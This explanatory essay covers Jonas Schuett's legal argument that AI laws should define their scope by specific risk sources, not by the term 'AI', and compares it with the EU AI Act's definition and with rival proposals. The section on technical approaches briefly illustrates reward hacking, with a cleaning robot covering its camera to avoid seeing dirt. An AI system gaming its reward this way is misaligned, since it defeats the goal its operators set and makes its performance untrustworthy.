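# Jonas Schuett's case for defining the scope of AI regulation by risk, not by the term "AI"

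## What problem does Schuett's paper address, and how did it develop?

The scope of a law is the range of cases to which it applies. Lawyers divide it into four dimensions: material scope (which things and activities the law covers), personal scope (which people and organisations), territorial scope (where), and temporal scope (when). For example, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the processing of personal data. It binds organisations that decide how to process such data and those that process it for them. It applies to organisations established in the EU and to some outside it, such as those that sell to people there, and it has applied since 25 May 2018.

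A law on artificial intelligence (AI) needs the same four answers, and the material scope is the hard one. People use "AI" for programs that play Go, programs that write text, and software that predicts from eye scans which patients will develop a blinding disease. A bad move by the Go program loses a game, but a wrong prediction by the eye software can deprive a patient of early treatment, and a text generator can produce propaganda in bulk. If the law imposed the same duties on all of them, those duties would be either absurdly strict for the Go program or too light to do much for the patient.

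Jonas Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019, rewritten in 2021) is a legal paper about this difficulty. Schuett argues that the material scope of AI regulations should not rely on the term "AI", because no existing definition of it meets the most important requirements for a legal definition. He proposes that lawmakers start from the specific risks they want to reduce and define the main sources of those risks, namely certain technical approaches (such as reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards), certain applications (such as facial recognition) and certain capabilities (such as physically interacting with the environment).

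Schuett's claim is narrow. He does not argue against regulating AI, and in the first version of the paper he expressly left open whom such a law should bind, where and from when, and which exemptions it would need. The GDPR, for instance, exempts people who process personal data for purely private or household purposes, although its general rule covers such processing.

### Terms, definitions and the aim of a law

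To define a law's scope, legislators have to choose a term and decide what it means, and these two choices are easy to confuse. In the GDPR, Article 2 sets the material scope with the term "personal data", and Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Either choice can go wrong on its own. A legislature can give a familiar word an unfamiliar meaning, so that people who have not read the definition misjudge whether the law covers them. It can also choose a suitable word but define it so loosely that the courts have to decide what it covers.

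Schuett argues that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to define the scope of regulation because the available definitions of AI are not good enough. A reader could agree about the definitions and still reject the conclusion, since a legislature could keep "AI" as a label and define it with a narrower list. The European Commission did something close to this in April 2021, when it proposed a law on "AI systems" and listed in an annex the techniques that would count as AI.

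Whether a definition is good enough depends on the law's aim. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that, given that aim, don't need regulation, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that the law should cover. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026), a commentary prompted by a US Senate bill on humanoid robots, gives an example of each. A law aimed at warehouse robots is over-inclusive if its definition also covers robot vacuum cleaners. A law aimed at humanoid robots is under-inclusive if it exempts machines with comparable vulnerabilities because they move on wheels instead of legs. If the first law were instead aimed at the safety of household appliances, its definition should cover the vacuum cleaners.

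Schuett ties definitions to risks because no one can tell which cases a definition wrongly includes without knowing the regulation's aim. The phrase "regulating AI" does not by itself state one.

### The author and the versions of the paper

Schuett has a law degree from Heidelberg and a doctorate from Goethe University Frankfurt. An earlier OECD profile, *Jonas Schuett*, lists roles as an expert adviser on AI at the UK Cabinet Office and an intern at Google DeepMind. He helped to found the Legal Priorities Project, a research organisation that has since become the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). The organisation hosted a seminar on a draft of the paper in February 2021 and included the manuscript in its working paper series.

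Schuett now goes by the name Jonas Freund. According to GovAI's staff page, *Jonas Freund*, he is a Senior Research Fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where he leads the Risk Management Team, and he sits on LawAI's board. LawAI's profile, *Jonas Freund*, lists the 2021 paper among his publications. Most of his later work is about risk management at the companies that build the most capable models, and includes papers on risk thresholds, safety cases and auditing. The paper on scope is an early part of that work, written when he still focused on how to draft statutes.

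The first version appeared in September 2019 under the title "A Legal Definition of AI". The title was misleading, since Schuett mainly recommended that lawmakers not use a legal definition of AI. He assessed four kinds of element that a drafter could use in a scope clause (the term AI, "designs", "use cases" and capabilities) against five requirements for legal definitions. He then asked how many elements a clause should combine, and whether one clause should govern a whole law or each part should have its own.

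From this he drew three conclusions, in blunter terms than he later used. First, it seemed impossible to him to define the material scope of a regulation that covers all sectors and is technology-neutral. Such a regulation could not refer to designs or use cases, which left only the term "AI" and capabilities, and definitions based on those two alone would always cover too much. Second, legislatures would have to update their definitions as techniques and uses changed, perhaps by putting a broad definition in the statute and a more specific one in administrative rules, which are easier to amend. Third, courts and authorities should avoid writing their own AI definitions, because these would be "entirely useless for legal purposes".

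The European Commission then proposed a law that applied to AI systems across sectors, roughly the kind of law whose scope Schuett had thought impossible to define. His rewrite, dated 22 August 2021, four months after the proposal, has the present title and discusses the Commission's text. He expanded the five requirements to six, changed "design" to "technical approach" and "use case" to "application", and added a section on how far the method would work for artificial general intelligence, meaning hypothetical systems that could match people across most intellectual tasks. He suggests that his findings could help to substantiate the proposal's lists of techniques and high-risk applications, but he expects the findings to matter more to lawmakers who have not yet drafted anything.

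The journal *Law, Innovation and Technology* published the paper in 2023 (volume 15, issue 1, pages 60–82). The record on SSRN, an online repository for working papers, cites the journal but still dates the text to August 2021. Quotations from here on come from the August 2021 manuscript unless the 2019 version is named.

Schuett's wording changed after 2021. In the 2021 abstract of *Defining the Scope of AI Regulations*, which is still on LawAI's page for the paper, Schuett suggested that policy makers adopt a "risk-based definition of AI". That phrase fit poorly with the abstract's opening sentence, in which Schuett told them not to use the term "AI". In the SSRN abstract, last revised in May 2024, Schuett calls a "risk-based approach" preferable and advises lawmakers to define the main sources of the relevant risks instead of AI. The later wording is more consistent, but the earlier wording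 is closer to what a legislature does when it keeps the term "AI" and changes the list of what the term covers. Whether a given statute follows Schuett's advice therefore depends on which abstract is used.

### The legal debate before Schuett

Other lawyers had worried about the definition of AI before Schuett. He divides earlier writers into two groups, those who wanted a legal definition and those who thought one was unworkable.

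The first camp includes Gary Lea's *Why we need a legal definition of artificial intelligence* (2015), Jacob Turner's book *Robot Rules* (2019) and a 2019 article by R. Martinez in the *Nevada Law Journal*. Lea argued on practical grounds that laws and policies "simply will not operate without" a legal definition. He proposed to avoid the philosophy of mind by focusing on what a regulator cares about, namely the products of AI engineers and the risks those products pose to the public. He concluded that the law should look to how engineers treat intelligence, and he used an informal definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across many environments.

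Lea saw the problem with this himself. A regulator who tests and certifies products has to break intelligence into separate abilities, such as movement or communication, and that may conflict with any definition of intelligence as something general. He also allowed that the law might eventually need more than one definition, as it does for "goodwill". The label "one legal definition" therefore describes his position only loosely. The separate abilities he described are close to what Schuett would later call capabilities.

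The opposing view had support outside law faculties. In 2016 a panel of AI researchers convened by Stanford University concluded that attempts to regulate AI in general would be misguided. Its reason, as quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, was that "there is no clear definition of AI (it isn't any one thing)" and that the risks differ widely. Two years later Reed (2018), in *How should we regulate artificial intelligence?*, argued that it was too early for a general system of AI regulation and that lawmakers should work incrementally. Reed's objection is partly about timing, so unlike the panel's, it would weaken as the risks became better known.

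Buiten (2019) made the fullest case against the available definitions in *Towards Intelligent Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. John McCarthy, who coined the term, defined AI as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, which is circular. Definitions based on autonomy are unreliable because what counts as autonomous depends on whom one asks and when. A self-driving car may seem autonomous, but it is unclear whether an ordinary car that keeps its distance automatically is. Definitions based on human intelligence shift as machines improve. Chess programs once counted as AI, but chess now seems fairly easy for a computer. Definitions that list everything from speech recognition to medical diagnosis would produce a regime "impossibly wide in scope", covering some uses that other laws already regulate. If the scope were unclear, firms would not know whether a rule applied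 to them, and judges would end up writing the definition.

Buiten concluded that lawmakers should focus on the concrete risks of machine-learning algorithms rather than on AI. These risks can arise in the input data, in testing or in the decision model. Schuett's position is very similar, but his aim was broader. Buiten was writing about transparency and asked what a duty to explain an algorithm could usefully require, while Schuett wanted a method for defining the scope of any AI law.

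Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, went further and doubted that a right definition exists. They cited laws whose definitions had already caused problems or soon could. California's legislature wanted to regulate social media bots, but defined "bot" so broadly that a person with a smartphone might qualify. Federal vehicle safety standards are written for human drivers, so they could exclude self-driving cars that drive better than people. Casey and Lemley advised lawmakers to regulate behaviour rather than things, or "verbs, not nouns". Where the law must distinguish robots from other entities, they proposed that courts decide case by case, using six functional criteria. If a definition was unavoidable, they recommended that it be short-lived and written by regulators rather than legislatures.

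Casey and Lemley largely agree with Schuett on the last point, since he too wanted the detailed definitions at a level that officials can revise quickly. But they thought judges were generally better placed than legislators to apply flexible standards, whereas Schuett in 2019 told judges to leave the definition of AI alone. The underlying disagreement is about who should bear the uncertainty. Case-by-case judgment adapts well to new machines, but a company learns whether the law covers its product only after somebody has sued. With a list of applications, the company knows in advance, but the list goes out of date.

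In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) surveyed AI researchers and reviewed published policy documents to see how each defined AI. Researchers favoured definitions that emphasise technical function, while policy makers compared systems with human thinking and behaviour. Krafft and colleagues noted that functional definitions cover more of the technology in use today, and that definitions based on human likeness apply best to hypothetical future systems. A legislature that used the kind of definition common in policy documents could therefore miss the systems that were already causing complaints.

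The search for a workable definition has continued. Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, argue that the definition in the EU's AI Act, the law that grew out of the 2021 proposal, establishes jurisdiction but is not enough for regulation in practice. Schuett would have lawmakers stop using the term "AI" to define the scope of regulation, but Tomić and Štimac want to keep the term and define AI systems by the components that do not change.

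The debate that Schuett entered had three gaps. First, critics of a legal definition had objected to circularity, breadth, bad timing and the pace of technical change, but had not agreed on what a legal definition has to achieve. Schuett therefore begins by setting out requirements. Second, the existing definitions needed testing against a single standard, which he attempts next. Third, drafters who accept that the term "AI" is unsuitable still have to write a scope clause, and the advice "verbs, not nouns" does not include the wording. Schuett's 2019 version contained sample clauses, including one that would limit a law to medical diagnostic software built with supervised or unsupervised learning (training on labelled or unlabelled examples).

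## Why does Schuett hold that no definition of "AI" is fit for a law?

Schuett checks existing definitions of AI against six requirements. He doubts that any definition could meet all six, because the term will always cover systems whose risks differ too much for the law to treat them alike.

### The six requirements

Schuett argues that a definition should not be over-inclusive, based on the EU law principle of proportionality. Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, EU action "shall not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties", and a law that burdens harmless systems goes further than necessary. The principle of effectiveness also requires that a definition not be under-inclusive, because a law cannot achieve its aim if it leaves out cases that cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

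A definition must also be precise enough that anyone applying it can tell whether a given case falls under it. Ideally, a system either meets a condition or does not. People bound by the law must also be able to understand the definition, so drafters should use words in their ordinary sense, and someone without expert knowledge should, at least in principle, be able to apply it.

The requirements that a definition be precise and understandable are based on the EU principle of legal certainty. The Court of Justice of the European Union restated this principle in *Heinrich* (2009), holding that people must be able to "ascertain unequivocally what their rights and obligations are". Security staff at Vienna airport had stopped Gottfried Heinrich because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The Court held that the list of banned articles could not bind passengers because the EU had never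 published the annex that contained it. US law has a similar principle, the vagueness doctrine. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". The Court held that a criminal statute is invalid if "men of common intelligence" must guess at its meaning.

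Neither case shows that a court would strike down a law for using the term "AI". The list in *Heinrich* was secret, and *Connally* concerned a criminal penalty. The two principles are more useful as standards for judging a draft than as grounds for challenging a law already in force.

The last two requirements, practicability and flexibility, are good legislative practice but do not bind the legislature. A definition is practicable if companies, authorities and courts can apply it with little effort, using information they usually have. It is flexible if it can accommodate technical progress, so the legislature does not have to keep amending it.

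### How definitions of AI score

McCarthy defined AI as the making of intelligent machines, which is less circular than it looks because he also defined intelligence, as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". In the 2019 version of the paper, Schuett objected that this only replaces one difficult word, "intelligence", with another, "goal". The definition is over-inclusive, because a calculator also achieves goals, and under-inclusive, because a dangerous system that fails to achieve its goals would fall outside the law.

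In the standard textbook on AI, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as something that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. An agent is intelligent if it can select the action that it should expect to maximise some measure of performance. Often nobody can say in advance which action that is. No system finds it every time, so a court would also have to decide how often a system must find it to count as intelligent. A diagnostic program that is often wrong might therefore escape regulation.

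The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote its 2019 definition for policy makers. It covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence their surroundings. This is easier to understand than the textbook version, but it excludes very little. A thermostat fits the definition because it decides when to turn on the heating to reach a temperature someone has chosen.

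The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act used similar wording but added the condition that the developer must have used at least one technique listed in Annex I. The list named machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and a third group that included statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (which updates probabilities using data) and optimisation. The condition makes the definition more precise, since developers know which techniques they used. But it narrows the definition only a little, because the list includes statistical approaches.

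Schuett gives definitions of AI the following scores.

| Requirement | Source | Do definitions of AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Proportionality | No |
| Not under-inclusive | Effectiveness | No |
| Precise | Legal certainty; vagueness doctrine | No |
| Understandable | Legal certainty; vagueness doctrine | Debatable |
| Practicable | Good legislative practice | Debatable |
| Flexible | Good legislative practice | Yes |

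Schuett calls this scoring "necessarily subjective", but that matters little for most of the table. Changing both "debatable" scores to "yes" would still leave three failures, all on requirements based on binding legal principles. The one clear success is easy to achieve, because a broad and abstract term survives technical change almost regardless of what it means.

Schuett's scoring on over-inclusion is less well supported. Whether a definition covers too much depends on the law's aim, but he scores the definitions without a particular law in mind. He argues that any definition of AI covers systems with such different risks that no single aim could justify regulating them all. This is convincing for a law that imposes burdensome duties on everything it covers, but less so for one that only requires public bodies to publish a list of the AI systems they use, since a broad definition might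 suit that aim well.

### Vague words and the courts

Schuett answers an objection, taken from Matthew Scherer's 2016 article on regulating AI, that laws are full of imprecise words and courts manage to apply them. He replies first that vagueness is a matter of degree, and "AI" is "close to the edge of the vagueness spectrum". Second, leaving the term vague only passes the problem from the legislature to the courts, which would have to work out a definition case by case, and their definition would have to meet the same requirements.

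Schuett offers no measure of vagueness and doesn't compare "AI" with any other legal term, so the first reply is mostly an assertion. "Reasonable care" is hardly more exact. A better argument for treating "AI" differently is that it would define the statute's scope. A driver who is unsure what reasonable care requires still knows that the law of negligence applies, but a company that is unsure whether its software is AI doesn't know whether it has to comply with the statute at all.

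Casey and Lemley, as well as Jacob Turner, thought that judges might be better than legislators at developing a definition. Schuett does not dispute this. He attributes their view to legal tradition, since lawyers from civil law countries such as Germany tend to favour definitions in statutes, while common law scholars are more used to definitions developed by courts. This concedes more than he suggests. If judges can define "AI" well, leaving the definition to them is sensible, and the advice to avoid the term is weaker in common law countries.

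### The "empty shell"

The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI, but Schuett argued that the definition served only symbolic purposes. He called the term an "empty shell", which the Commission had presumably used for communication, and said that two lists determined what the rules covered: the techniques in Annex I and the high-risk uses in Annex III. A company that sold software for ranking job applicants could look up its technique in one list and its use in the other, without also having to decide whether the software was "really" AI.

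He added that the Commission had explained at length why its approach was proportionate, future-proof and good for legal certainty, which suggested that it thought other approaches might not be. This proves little, because the Commission was defending a text that contained a definition of AI and evidently believed that such a text could meet these criteria.

The "empty shell" reading of the 2021 proposal is persuasive. Schuett recommended that the Commission state, for example in the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law), that the scope did not depend on the term. The EU's legislators instead revised the definition. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, narrowed the list of techniques to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. In June 2023 the European Parliament replaced the list with wording close to the OECD's. The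 final Act, adopted in June 2024, largely follows the OECD's definition, as revised in November 2023. Truth on the Market's *Navigating the AI Frontier, Part I* (2024) described the result as still very broad and cited a fear, dating from the first drafts, that the law would cover "virtually all software".

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can work with at least some independence from people. It may or may not adapt after deployment. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit, and it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". An output might be a decision, a recommendation, a prediction or a piece of content, and it must be able to affect a physical or virtual environment.

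Most of this definition excludes almost no software. All software runs on machines, and adaptiveness is optional. The autonomy requirement is easy to meet, because a program that needs a person to type in the data still qualifies if it produces the output by itself. The definition therefore relies on the word "infers" to separate AI from other software. In recital 12, the legislators call the capability to infer a key characteristic of AI systems, and they exclude systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

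### What the Commission excluded

The Act requires the Commission to explain the definition, and the Commission published guidelines in February 2025, the month the definition began to apply. In April, Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) noted that the Commission had approved the guidelines but not yet formally adopted them. It did so on 29 July.

In the adopted version of its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission calls the definition "decisive" for the scope of the Act, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the definition is empty. The Commission interprets the definition's central word, "infers", by looking at how developers built the system. A system infers if they used AI techniques, which recital 12 names as machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The list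 of techniques therefore still shapes the definition, although the legislators moved it from an annex to a recital and removed the statistical group.

The European Commission describes four kinds of software that fall outside the definition:

- Systems that improve mathematical optimisation, such as a machine-learning model that speeds up a weather simulation or helps to allocate a satellite's bandwidth. The Commission mentions linear and logistic regression here, two long-established statistical methods.
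- Basic data processing, such as sorting a customer database or showing sales figures on a dashboard.
- Classical heuristics, meaning rules of thumb that a programmer has written, as in a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions.
- Simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

The Commission is right to exclude clear cases such as spreadsheets, but its reasons are weak. A system that infers may still fall outside the definition if it does not go beyond "basic data processing", and one sign of that is many years of use. A technique could therefore leave the scope of the law simply because people have used it for long enough. In 2019 Schuett quoted a familiar remark, "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more", as evidence that the term's meaning shifts over time, and the Commission's approach comes close to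 making that remark a legal test.

The Commission is also unclear about rules that people write. It counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, although human experts supplied the knowledge in them. It excludes the chess program, yet lists search and optimisation among the knowledge-based techniques that make a system AI. According to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a commentary on the February text, the examples follow no obvious logic, and the Commission magnified the contradictions already in recital 12.

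Logistic regression estimates the probability of an outcome, such as a borrower defaulting, from past cases in which the outcome is known. The Commission's guidelines put "linear or logistic regression methods" outside the definition of an AI system. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), a response by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argues that this exclusion applies only where the method helps to optimise some other computation. On this reading, a system is still AI if an authority uses logistic regression in it to assess who is eligible for public assistance. The reading fits the Commission's examples, which are about simulations and satellites, but the Commission's wording doesn't state this limit, so a company that wanted to avoid the Act could quote it.

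### Who has had to resolve the vagueness?

Schuett expected a vague definition to pass the problem on to the courts. So far the European Commission has had to deal with most of it, and has not settled it. The Commission says that its guidelines are not binding, that nobody should apply the definition mechanically, and that exhaustive lists of what falls inside or outside it are impossible. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

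The Sofia District Court in Bulgaria has sent the Court of Justice two sets of questions about the Act. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, believes these are the first cases before any EU court to directly invoke the Act's substantive provisions. In one of them, *Yettel Bulgaria*, a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025), the customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees fell under Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The Official Journal of the European Union's notice, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), lists 17 questions, none about how to interpret Article 3(1). The Bulgarian court could naturally have asked about that, because software that only multiplies a customer's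 usage by a tariff follows rules written entirely by people and so probably isn't AI under the Act.

The other case, *DZI*, is a dispute between two insurers. An expert prepared a report for the court using software that, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026), simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. The Bulgarian judges want to know whether this is high-risk AI under the Annex III entry for systems that assist judicial authorities. They describe the program as one that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence", which leaves open whether it is an AI system at all. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which still listed the case as pending in August 2026, the difficulty lies in the wording of Annex III. The expert is not a judicial authority, but any error in the software still carries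 over into the court's judgment.

Both disputes therefore depend on what the software is used for, which is roughly what Schuett would have expected if the definition were an empty shell. Two references from one court are little evidence, though, and Smith doubts that either can yet succeed under Article 86.

The legislators also left the definition of an AI system unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). To lighten the burden on harmless products, the legislators instead rewrote the definition of "safety component", a term tied to risk that helps decide whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk.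 According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), AI functions that only assist users or improve performance will no longer automatically bring the duties for high-risk AI, provided that their failure would not endanger health or safety.

### The case for a broad definition

A definition burdens companies only if duties follow from it. The European Commission points out that the great majority of AI systems face no requirements under the AI Act, because the duties attach to prohibited practices, high-risk uses and a few cases that call for transparency. As adopted in 2024, the Act also contained one general duty, to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. The Commission considers a spam filter an AI system, but its maker has almost nothing to do. The proportionality objection is much weaker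 if a law defines AI broadly but imposes duties narrowly. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021), in *More Than Meets The AI*, argued that a narrower definition would make the Act better targeted and less expensive, but a shorter list of high-risk uses could achieve much the same.

A narrow definition also makes a law easier to evade. If a law covered only neural networks, a lender could switch to a logistic regression trained on the same biased loan records, and the same applicants might lose out for the same reasons. Schuett wanted the EU to distinguish between techniques, arguing that a recruiting system built on "a simple statistical approach" poses different risks from one built on supervised learning. But a logistic regression trained on past hiring decisions is a simple statistical method that also learns from labelled examples, which is how Schuett defines supervised learning.

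The objection about precision still holds, but it applies to fewer cases. Whether a spam filter counts as AI hardly matters if the answer doesn't change anyone's legal duties. The definition matters a great deal when simple software has a high-risk use. An agency that scores benefit claims with logistic regression has all the high-risk duties if its software counts as AI and none if it doesn't. Those duties will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than the original Act provided, so the agencies and companies with the strongest reason to contest the definition have not yet had to comply.

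## What should a law define instead, and does that work better?

Schuett proposes that legislatures define the sources of a risk instead of AI, and in 2019 he set out three steps. The legislature chooses the risk it wants to reduce, identifies which property of a system is responsible for that risk, and defines that property precisely. For example, if legislators worry that police will arrest the wrong person because of a bad photo match, they would identify facial recognition as the source of the risk and define that, without having to ask whether the software is intelligent.

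### Three kinds of property

Schuett sorts these properties into technical approaches (how developers make a system), applications (what people use it for) and capabilities (what it can do).

Schuett's main example of a technical approach is reinforcement learning. He defines it as learning a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from reward signals to maximise a value function (roughly, the total expected reward). One risk is harmful side effects. A cleaning robot rewarded only for removing dirt could knock over a vase, because its reward doesn't penalise that. Another is reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its reward. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no dirt could cover its camera. Supervised and unsupervised learning carry a different risk, which is that systems trained on biased data can reproduce the bias, for example when selecting job applicants.

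Facial recognition is an application, which Schuett defines, following a group of EU data protection authorities, as the automatic processing of digital images of faces to identify, verify or categorise people. Its risks are loss of privacy and racial and gender bias, which is especially worrying when police use the software. For self-driving cars, he suggests that a law use the six levels of automation in an existing engineering standard, SAE J3016.

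One capability Schuett lists is physical interaction, the ability to sense and manipulate the physical environment. Only a system with this ability can directly injure someone or damage property. Another is automated decision-making, which means making decisions by technological means without human involvement. A law that used this element would exclude systems that only make suggestions, and would address the risk that people lose control of the systems they operate. Schuett also lists the ability to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. This element would cover a virtual assistant that can buy products, but not one that only reminds its user of friends' birthdays.

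Schuett scores the three categories against the same six requirements he used for definitions of AI.

| Requirement | "AI" | Technical approaches | Applications | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
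| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

The term "AI" clearly meets one of the criteria for a legal definition. Definitions based on technical approaches meet three, and those based on applications or capabilities meet four each. Most of the improvement is in how easily people can apply the definition. All three alternatives still leave out cases the law should cover, and only definitions based on applications avoid including cases it shouldn't.

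Some of the scores are also generous. Application-based definitions pass on over-inclusion because legislators will often target a risk specific to one application, in which case the definition fits almost automatically. Schuett fails these definitions on under-inclusion because systems used in the same context don't all pose the same risks, but that is a reason to think the definition covers too much. A better reason to fail them would be that the same risk also arises in applications the legislature did not list. On understandability, Schuett expects developers and the non-technical people responsible for a system to understand a definition of reinforcement learning. His own requirement was stricter because it included people without expert knowledge.

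### Combining elements

Schuett recommends combining elements to reduce over-inclusion. The 2019 version advises using two to four. The later version gives the example of a regulation that applies to "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning".

A law that defined its scope only as facial recognition would cover both a police search of a photo database and a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner. Adding "for law enforcement purposes" would exclude the phone, but it would also exclude a supermarket that uses the same software as the police to look for known shoplifters and may accuse the wrong customer.

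The third condition, supervised learning, is less useful. It would exclude some risky police systems, and it is hard to think of a harmless one that it would exclude. For example, Eigenfaces, an early method of recognising faces by computer, uses a statistical technique that needs no labelled examples. The law would not cover a police force that used it, even if the software wrongly identified many innocent people.

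Any clause of this kind involves the same trade-off. When drafters join conditions with "and", each new condition can remove systems from the clause's scope but never add any. Some of the removed systems will be harmless, and others will be just as risky as those that remain. Adding alternatives with "or" can widen the scope instead. "Supervised or unsupervised learning" would bring eigenfaces back into scope, along with any harmless system built in a similar way. If the list grows to include nearly every technique, as in the Commission's 2021 proposal, the condition excludes almost nothing.

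Schuett claims that combining elements reduces over-inclusion and increases precision. The claim about over-inclusion is right, but the one about precision is doubtful, because a company contesting the law can now argue about three terms instead of one. Combining elements with "and" also worsens under-inclusion, which all three categories had already failed to avoid. A further condition is worth adding only if the harmless cases it excludes matter more than the dangerous ones it excludes. In Schuett's example, "based on supervised learning" probably fails that test, but "for law enforcement purposes" may pass it, at least if the legislature is concerned about wrongful arrest.

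The 2019 version also suggests nesting scopes, with a broad scope for the law and narrower ones for some of its parts. For example, a law could require police forces to publish a list of all facial recognition systems they use, but require bias tests only for those trained on labelled photos. Nesting reduces the harm from a drafting mistake, because a system wrongly exempted from the tests would still be on the public list, where journalists or legislators could notice it.

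### How easy is it to identify a technical approach?

Schuett rates technical approaches as precise because it is "easy to determine" whether a system is based on one. This is true of a system built with a single method, but developers of current chatbots use several. They first train a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They then typically train it on examples of good answers (supervised learning) and reward it for giving good answers of its own (reinforcement learning).

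A law on "systems based on reinforcement learning" would have to state how much reinforcement learning is enough. If any amount counts, the law covers most major chatbots, whatever people use them for. If reinforcement learning has to be the main method, regulators need a way to compare it with the other training methods, perhaps by the computing power each one uses or its effect on the model's behaviour. Next-word prediction is also hard to classify as supervised or unsupervised learning. It is not obviously supervised, because nobody labels the text. But Schuett defines unsupervised learning as learning without explicit feedback, and the model does get feedback, because the text contains the correct next word.

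AI systems have combined methods for some time. In *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023) use AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as an example of reinforcement learning because it improved by playing against itself millions of times. But its developers had first trained it on records of human games, which is supervised learning. Mökander and colleagues also note that hybrid systems combine neural networks with symbolic representations of knowledge.

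Schuett says that information about a system's technical approach is easy to obtain, which is true mainly for developers. A police force that buys facial recognition software may have only the seller's description of how it works. But the force knows what it uses the software for, which is one reason for a law to define its scope by applications rather than technical approaches.

### The costs Schuett conceded

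In 2019 Schuett accepted that his method ruled out a general, technology-neutral AI law and would require frequent updates. The first drawback now looks smaller than he thought. The EU put many application-specific rules into one law by listing high-risk uses in an annex, and in 2021 he described the Commission's approach as similar to his own. But such a law is general only in form, because until the list changes, the high-risk duties don't help someone harmed by an unlisted use.

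The need for updates is harder to avoid. Schuett rates technical approaches "unknown" on flexibility because nobody knows whether developers will keep using today's methods. Defining a technique more broadly would make the definition last longer, he notes, but also make it less precise. A list of applications would need updates because new ones will almost certainly appear. Capabilities are the most durable basis for a definition, but on their own they cover too much, since both an industrial robot and a vending machine can manipulate their surroundings.

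### Two rival proposals

Mökander and colleagues reviewed methods of classifying AI systems and grouped the methods into three models. They focused on voluntary governance inside companies and referred readers to Schuett for legal definitions. In earlier interviews at a biopharmaceutical company, two of them found that unclear scope was one of the main obstacles to governing AI. Organisations struggled even to list their AI systems.

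The first model, the switch, classifies a system by whether it meets the definition of AI. It is simple, but it tends to cover too much or too little. The ladder ranks uses by risk. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, for example, proposed five levels, from no special measures to a complete or partial ban. The ladder adapts well to new technology, but someone has to assess the risk of each use, and a manager who wants a project to go ahead has a reason to understate that risk. The matrix classifies systems along several dimensions, which in the OECD's version are the context, the data, the model, and the task and output. It describes systems most fully but takes the most work, and its categories may go out of date as technology changes.

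Schuett's combined clause is a small matrix that works as a switch. Whether a system is covered depends on how developers built it, what people use it for and what it can do, but the result is always yes or no. That suits a law because, as Mökander and colleagues point out, a court has to decide exactly what a law covers, while a company can tolerate some ambiguity about which systems its internal policy covers. The ladder has the advantage of varying the duties, so a system near a boundary doesn't have to face all of them or none. The models can also be combined. Mökander and colleagues read the 2021 EU proposal as using a switch to decide what counted as AI and a ladder to decide which duties applied.

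Waller (2022), in *Defining ‘artificial intelligence’ for regulation*, argues that regulation should target things people do that may harm others, whatever technology they use, instead of trying to classify systems. Waller's criteria for a law's scope match Schuett's six requirements, in the same order, but Waller does not name him. For Waller, "artificial intelligence" names a research field, like physics, and a law on AI makes no more sense than a law on physics would. Waller thinks regulators should look at areas such as medical diagnosis or policing, at how new methods change them, and at the harm that could follow.

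In Schuett's terms, Waller keeps applications and drops technical approaches. This removes the loophole in the facial recognition example, because a wrongful arrest is equally harmful whichever method the software used. It also avoids the problem of chatbots trained in several ways. But a law may need to impose duties before anyone is harmed, such as testing software or keeping records of its training data. Such a law has to specify which software it covers, so it still faces part of the definition problem. Waller also thinks experiments generally need not concern regulators until they leave the laboratory, but that position is weak if the system being tested can already reach the internet.

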